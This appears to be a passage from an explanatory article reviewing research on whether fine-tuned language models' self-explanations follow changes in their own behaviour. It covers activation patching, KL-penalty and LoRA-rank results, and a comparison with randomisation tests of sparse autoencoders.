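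The lower figure for refusals may partly reflect noise. In that task, the model wrote free text and another model judged whether it was a refusal. Some differences between old and new behaviour could come from random sampling, which no explanation could predict. Asking the original model the same question twice would show how often this happens.

The new behaviour might also have been easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the new model correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the new model achieved when explaining itself. The main result also held on the multiple-choice task for four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

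This could work because the request for an explanation contains the original question, so the model can work out its answer without the hint and report that. It would do so with its current weights, so the explanation would change whenever the answer did. This wouldn't require any general ability to inspect its own reasoning, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has one.

### Do answers and explanations share activations?

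If the model reuses the same computation for both tasks, changing its activations should affect the answer and the explanation together. Guo and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers, and copied activations at one layer and one token position at a time. The effect on an output logit $\ell$ is

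$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{recipient}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the logit is 2 in the recipient run, 6 in the source run and 5 after patching, the effect is 0.75. The researchers measured the effect of each patch on the answer and on the explanation, then correlated the two effects across all positions.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained with the KL penalty | 0.89 |
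| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 |
| Original model | 0.20 |

The gap between 0.89 and 0.53 is the best evidence here, since both models had learned to give explanations. The original model is a weaker comparison because it could barely do the task, with an explanation match of 14 to 18% when given examples in the prompt. A high correlation shows that the same positions matter for both outputs, but not that the model uses them in the same way.

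The results were also less clear for the answer without the hint, which is what the explanation has to report. Patching produced a positive correlation in one direction, but not when the researchers swapped the source and recipient. They don't know why the results differed.

### Why does the explanation follow the behaviour?

Guo and colleagues proposed that explanations follow current behaviour when the training explanations stay mostly correct for the model throughout training. The penalty would help by limiting how far behaviour drifts. In support, the effect appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, where behavioural match also rose sharply.

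In a more direct test, they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% agreed and collapsed at 60% or below. Agreement with the original model's behaviour stayed at about 50% throughout, so closeness to the original did not explain the effect.

Other results don't fit the hypothesis. When Guo and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, behaviour drifted further from the original and the training explanations became less accurate. Under the hypothesis, the effect should have shrunk. Instead, the match with both models fell, but faster for the old model, so the gap widened. There was no gap at the lowest of the six learning rates. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence against their hypothesis and suggest that several factors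 interact.

The 70% threshold may not be general either. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour. Only 53% of these were correct for the original Qwen. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although its explanation match fell from 88% to 69%. The threshold test used random errors and a learning rate five times as high as usual. At the usual rate, even frequent random errors did little harm.

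The effect also appeared only when fine-tuning had enough freedom to change the weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and its rank sets their size. With this method, the effect was absent at ranks up to 80 and grew as the rank rose from 96 to 256. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so the amount of drift can't explain why the effect appeared only at higher ranks.

A model's explanations can also reflect changes in its behaviour that come from other training. Guo and colleagues added nonsense multiple-choice questions to the training data, with answers but no explanations. The model then explained its behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% on new nonsense questions. A model that had never trained on the nonsense questions explained the first model's behaviour on them no better than chance.

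### Large and small changes compared

Heap and colleagues replace all of a model's weights and check whether a score changes. Guo and colleagues change some of a model's answers and check whether the explanations of those answers change to match.

| | Heap and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Complete randomisation | Limited drift during fine-tuning |
| What they compare | Average scores for many features | Each explanation with the model's actual answers |
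| Is the correct explanation known? | No | Yes, from asking with and without the cue |
| Bad result | The scores stay high | The explanations still describe the old behaviour |

Completely randomising a language model would be useless for testing its self-explanations. A random model writes random tokens, so its explanations would always differ from the trained model's, even if the trained model's were unfaithful. A small change to the model is a harder test because the explanation has to change on the right questions and stay the same on the others. This is a stricter requirement than proportionality, which concerns only how much an explanation changes.

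The result of the test with small changes is also narrower, because it covers only questions about the effect of removing one known cue, in models trained on explanations for that task. An explanation could be correct that a hint changed the model's answer but wrong about how the model used the hint. The result does not support explanations from models without this training.

One could test sparse autoencoders similarly by fine-tuning a language model to change one behaviour, such as refusing medical questions, and then checking whether the features that changed most had labels related to medicine or refusal. The usual scores are poorly suited to this because they average over 100 or 200 features chosen at random from tens of thousands, and such a sample would probably leave out the few that changed.
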